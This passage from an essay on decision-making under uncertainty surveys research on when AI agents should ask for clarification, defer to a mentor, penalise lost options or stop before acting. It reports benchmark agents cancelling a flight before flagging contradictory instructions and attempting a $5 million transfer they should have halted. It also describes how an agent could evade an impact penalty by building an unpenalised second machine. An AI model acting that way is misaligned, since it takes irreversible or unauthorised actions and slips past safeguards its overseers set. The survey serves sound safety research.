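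Now suppose he can see the first coin before deciding. On the risk-weighted rule, the gamble is worth 24 if the coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails. Since it is still worth 23 on expected utility, he would gamble either way. Looking would therefore lead him to take a gamble he now thinks is worse than passing, so he should refuse to look, even though looking carries no penalty.

This happens because risk-averse theories sometimes favour avoiding facts. If such a theory has at least enough influence to break ties in an agent's decisions, the agent may avoid facts too, despite being only partly persuaded by the theory. Russell compares this to the argument that people should not kill animals if animals might have moral status. Similarly, if avoiding information might be rational, then it sometimes is. Russell proves that an agent can always value both moral information and facts only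 if it has ruled out risk-averse theories altogether. Russell is unsure whether to give up always valuing moral information, give up always valuing facts, or take the conflict as support for theories that allow people to avoid information.

The conflict doesn't affect someone who is sure they should maximise expected value and is uncertain only about which outcomes are good. The trustee can still value both the diary and a price forecast, and the foundation leader can still pay for research into the moral value of hens. Rethink Priorities' donor is in a harder position because they are unsure how cautious to be. In Neth's argument, an agent may refuse free information for a different reason, namely doubts about its own updating.

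If people can doubt their attitude to risk, they can also doubt the rule for combining theories, then the rule for choosing that rule, and so on. Weatherson and others have used this regress as an objection to the whole project. Russell replies that doubt about the rule is just more doubt about which theory is right, so it needs no further layer of rules. What a person should do depends on the correct rule, whether or not they know it. This stops the regress, but it means some people won't be able to find out what they should do. In practice, a trustee can check whether the same act is best under every plausible rule. If it is, it doesn't matter which rule is correct.

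### Options that the agent cannot rank

An agent may have two standards and no way to trade one against the other, as Levi thought possible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules for an agent that has several utility functions and doesn't combine them. The first rule rejects an act only if some other act is better on every utility function. The second keeps every act that is best on at least one.

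Suppose the trustee can fell the forest, thin it properly (worth 6 under A and −1 under B) or leave it. A trustee who rejects an act only when another is better under both objectives may do any of the three, because none is better than another under both. A trustee who keeps only acts that are best under some objective may fell the forest or leave it, but not thin it. A colleague certain of the averaged objective would thin it, so this trustee's decision is definitely sensitive to the uncertainty. For the more permissive trustee there is no definite answer, because thinning is allowed but not required. Credences don't affect what either trustee may do.

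Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. If the trustee thought felling and leaving were exactly equal, a bonus of 0.1 for felling would make felling the better option. A trustee who cannot rank them still cannot do so with the bonus, because felling remains much better under A and much worse under B.

The difference matters to anyone trying to learn a person's objective from their choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers of language models commonly show people two answers and require them to pick the better one. A person who cannot rank the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a machine built on the assumption that she can rank everything. Someone who finds two answers too similar to tell apart could compare them more carefully, but that wouldn't help her,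 because each answer may be clearly better by a different one of her standards.

One proposal is to let people keep both options and have the machine learn more than one utility function. In a small test, a simulated person with two utility functions made 100 choices among 60 options, and the method recovered the general shape of both functions.

Suppose the forest's founder cares about both the beneficiaries' income and the forest's survival and cannot weigh one against the other. Every year she tells a program whether she would fell the forest, and she can answer only yes or no. She answers yes about half the time, so the program estimates that felling the forest and leaving it standing are worth about the same to her. When a sawmill offers a small bonus, the program fells the forest. If she could have answered that she was unable to choose, the program might have learned that the bonus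 was no reason to fell it.

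## How can an artificial agent recognise these decisions as it acts?

The founder's program makes one decision about felling each year. A program that manages someone's files, bookings or payments may take hundreds of steps in an hour, and nobody can draw up a table of candidate objectives for each one. It needs a quick way to find the few steps where doubt about the person's wishes should change what it does. Most recent work on this problem is about agents that use a large language model to read a request in ordinary language and carry it out with other software.

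### When a question is worth asking

The trustee's rule for consulting the historian also works here. The agent should ask if the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from this rule and traces it to earlier research on software that shares control with its user. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, for example, recommended using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking into account the burden it imposes.

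Suppose an assistant is tidying a folder and is 98% sure that its user no longer needs some old drafts. Clearing them gains 5 if she doesn't need them, and interrupting her with a question loses 0.5. If she does need them, deleting them permanently loses 100, while moving them to the recycle bin loses only 1, because she can restore them. Asking before a permanent deletion avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the assistant should ask. Asking before using the bin avoids an expected loss of only 0.02, so it should not ask. (If it can do either, it should use the bin without asking.) The assistant is equally confident in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence can't get both right.

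*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out several rules that researchers have proposed. Under the oldest, a program should decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for declining. Under a later rule, the program should hand over a decision only if its own expected loss is greater than the adviser's expected loss plus the loss from asking, so even a very unsure program should not consult someone who knows no better.

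Lin and colleagues describe a method for choosing what to ask a user about what she wants. The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain and asks it only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking. Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty, usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If the assistant thinks eight names for a new folder are equally likely to please the user, asking for the name gains 3 bits, while asking whether she still needs the drafts gains only 0.14 bits. The assistant will therefore ask about the name, which she could change in a second, instead of the drafts, unless the designer counts only the uncertainty that matters to the decision.

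*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by working with rewards. A language model estimates how good a proposed answer would be under each interpretation of the request, and the agent averages these estimates, weighted by its credence in each interpretation. The average is the value of acting now under the averaged objective, and a question is worth asking only if the agent expects to do sufficiently better after the reply. Errors in the estimates can make the agent misjudge whether to ask.

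*CONTRA* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that write software, by looking for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. In tests with four language models and up to five questions per task, it struck a better balance between missing necessary questions and asking needless ones than competing methods did. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions.

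The benefit of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. A travel assistant may be equally likely to fail just before and just after it cancels a flight, but only a question asked before the cancellation can save the seat. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal that agents should therefore estimate how much stopping would help rather than how likely they are to fail. The two can diverge whenever a step is hard to reverse.

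### Doubt about wishes and doubt about facts

An agent can often look up a fact it is unsure about, but it usually has to ask its user what she wants. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs a model to ask only about the user's intent, and never about data it could retrieve with its tools. Looking up a fact can also make a question about the user's wishes unnecessary. If someone orders a shirt without naming a colour, the assistant should check the stock first, because it doesn't need to ask if the shop has only blue ones.

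Many agents report a single confidence score, which mixes doubt about the next action with doubt about the request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates them by prompting the model at every step for both its confidence that the next action will help and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score ranges from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If it is at least 0.5, the agent asks the user for clarification.

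Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. A shopping request might no longer specify a colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". Across five models, the method identified incomplete requests better than two methods that use a single score. On household tasks, its average clarification score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher than the first method's and 36% higher than the second's.

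The results varied widely between models and tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked questions about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, while GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked questions about fewer than 4% of the incomplete household requests. The extra self-assessment may also have distracted the agents slightly, since they completed 27.0% of all tasks with it and 28.6% with the simplest method.

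In these tests, asking a question counts as correct whenever a detail is missing, even if the shopper would be happy with any colour. So they measure how well an agent recognises incomplete requests, which is only part of recognising sensitive decisions. Like the confidence rule in the folder example, the fixed threshold does not account for how bad a wrong guess would be.

Handing a decision to a more capable model helps mainly with doubt about facts and methods. If a user has not said which mug she wants, the more capable model lacks that information too. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap model with a large one that takes over when the small model's probabilities indicate high uncertainty about its next action. In simulated household tasks, one small model succeeded 68% of the time alone and up to 81% with help from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 alone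 succeeded 78% of the time. The small model handed over only about 15% of decisions. Handing over steps at random did nearly as well, at 77%, so much of the improvement came simply from using the large model for some of the steps.

An agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide even to its own success. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, when an agent may already have done something it can't undo.

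### Asking for help where mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying every action and observing the results, which fails if one of the actions is fatal. Suppose one door leads to a high reward forever and another to a low reward forever, and nothing shows which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without help, but an agent could ask someone who knows.

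*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe, here meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. This aim is demanding, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 situations has only a 37% chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe.

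Plaut and colleagues want the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor overall while asking for advice in a shrinking share of rounds. They assume that applying the mentor's action from one situation in another reduces safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two, so advice carries over between similar situations. For example, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot.

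Even with this assumption, the aim is impossible in general. For any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there is a series of situations in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The aim becomes achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. At each step, their agent does the following:

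1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It looks for a similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it acts on its prediction, though it still asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

The 2025 guarantee compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that walks through the wrong door therefore keeps losing ground at every later step. Over T steps, both the shortfall and the number of questions grow at a rate of roughly

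T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would involve questions on about 3% of steps if n is 1, but on about 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, it would take about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the share down to 1%. The formula is an upper limit, so an agent might do better in practice, but the guarantee alone promises little in a complicated world.

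This agent doesn't need a list of candidate objectives. It never observes a reward, and the guarantee holds for any reward function. But it asks about unfamiliar situations regardless of the stakes, so the decisions it recognises are not always sensitive ones. It also measures itself against the mentor, so if the mentor is wrong about the objective, the agent will learn to be wrong too.

The agent must also see its whole situation, reach the mentor whenever it needs to, and measure exactly how similar two situations are. The last requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

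### Penalising lost options

An earlier approach penalises an agent for closing off options, in case some of them matter to whoever knows the right objective. It needs no mentor or list of candidate objectives. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach after an action than under a baseline such as doing nothing.

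Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer gives the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent then scores each action a by

R(a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a program earns 10 by felling the forest and has three auxiliary goals. It could achieve 5 on each if it does nothing, and 5, 1 and 0 if it fells the forest. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.6 of the do-nothing total of 15. With λ at 10, felling scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the program fells the forest, but with λ at 20, felling scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the program leaves it standing.

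In small simulated worlds, random auxiliary goals were often enough to stop an agent from doing needless damage. But the penalty has several known failures, some of which depend on the baseline. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work, as in Krakovna's example of an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but the agent then has to predict delayed effects separately. Stuart Armstrong also pointed out that an agent could build a second machine that pursues the main reward without a penalty while keeping the agent's abilities at the baseline.

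The penalty also differs from the earlier analysis of when to wait. If the trustee can't learn anything more, the permanence of felling is no reason to leave the trees, but the penalty applies anyway. In the rare frog case, acting was the only way to keep an option open. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the breeding programme, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would neither penalise the programme nor give it credit for saving the frog.

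### Preparing for the worst plausible rewards

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) try to make caution emerge from an agent's uncertainty about its reward function. They train many neural networks separately to predict rewards from the same experience. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations but tend to differ in new ones, so the networks serve as a rough set of candidate objectives.

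Their k-of-N method draws N of these reward functions at random, finds the k of them under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k. It then repeats this with new draws. If k equals N, the agent maximises the averaged objective. If k is 1 and N is 20, it prepares for something close to the worst case. A trustee who thinks A and B equally likely would fell the forest under the first setting and almost certainly leave it under the second.

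In the first experiment, an agent saw handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. It could also choose an action that always gave a reward of 0.25, which the researchers call asking for help. They then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen. A single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 29% of them when it had to handle all the pictures together, and on 89% when it prepared for each picture separately. When it prepared separately for letters, it asked for help on 68%, and many of the exceptions were letters such as "o" and "s" that look like digits. The cautious policies still named at least 96.9% of the familiar digits correctly.

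"Help" in this experiment gives a fixed reward of 0.25 and no information. The agent therefore chooses it as a safe option, because it is averse to risk across its candidate objectives, and not to learn. Some of the benefit could also come from better credences. An agent that thought each of the ten digits equally likely to be the right answer for a shoe would value each guess at 0.1, and would choose the certain 0.25 even without risk aversion.

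Another experiment had no obviously safe action. A simulated car learned to drive on a road where obstacles appeared only on the verges, and then met obstacles in its lane. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds than the less cautious ones, which almost always drove at full speed.

The agents had to learn that the help action gave a reliable reward before they could be cautious. Networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, had not yet learned this, and stronger settings did not make them more cautious. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards. It needs exact calculations that are feasible only in small problems.

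### Whether current agents stop in time

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a failed check, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

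The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, but stopped correctly on only 59% of the tasks they should not have. The table shows how the average score varied with the reason to stop.

| Reason to stop | What is mainly in doubt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions conflict | The user's wishes | 33% |
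| The request could mean several actions | The user's wishes | 39% |
| A detail is missing | The user's wishes | 51% |
| Evidence conflicts | Facts | 28% |
| An essential tool fails | How to do the task | 56% |
| No suitable tool exists | How to do the task | 67% |
| The stakes are very high | Wishes or facts | 36% |
| A risk emerges during the task | Wishes or facts | 55% |

Agents were best at noticing when they lacked the means to do something. They did much worse when instructions or evidence conflicted, so doubt about what was wanted was not clearly harder to recognise than doubt about facts. An overall score would hide these differences. When the stakes were very high, scores ranged from 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

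The models stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved actions such as deleting a file or sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. An agent that weighed the consequences of a mistake would tend to show the opposite pattern, stopping more readily before changing something than before writing a report.

Some agents recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the relevant information, so more information would not have helped in those cases.

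Models that were good at carrying out tasks were not necessarily good at stopping. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 92% of the tasks it should have carried out but stopped correctly on only 44% of the others. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 77% and 79%. Stopping seems to be trainable, since it improved by 13 percentage points between generations of Claude and by 22 between generations of Gemini. All the models date from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better. The test also treats stopping as either right or wrong, without considering how much an interruption would burden the user.

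Designers can also add a check outside the model. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, the developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible and carries out those that never are automatically. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask. With suitable labels, this check would make the assistant ask before permanently deleting the drafts and let it move them to the recycle bin without asking. But it would also interrupt a user to approve an upload she had just requested, because the labels don't account for how likely she is to object.
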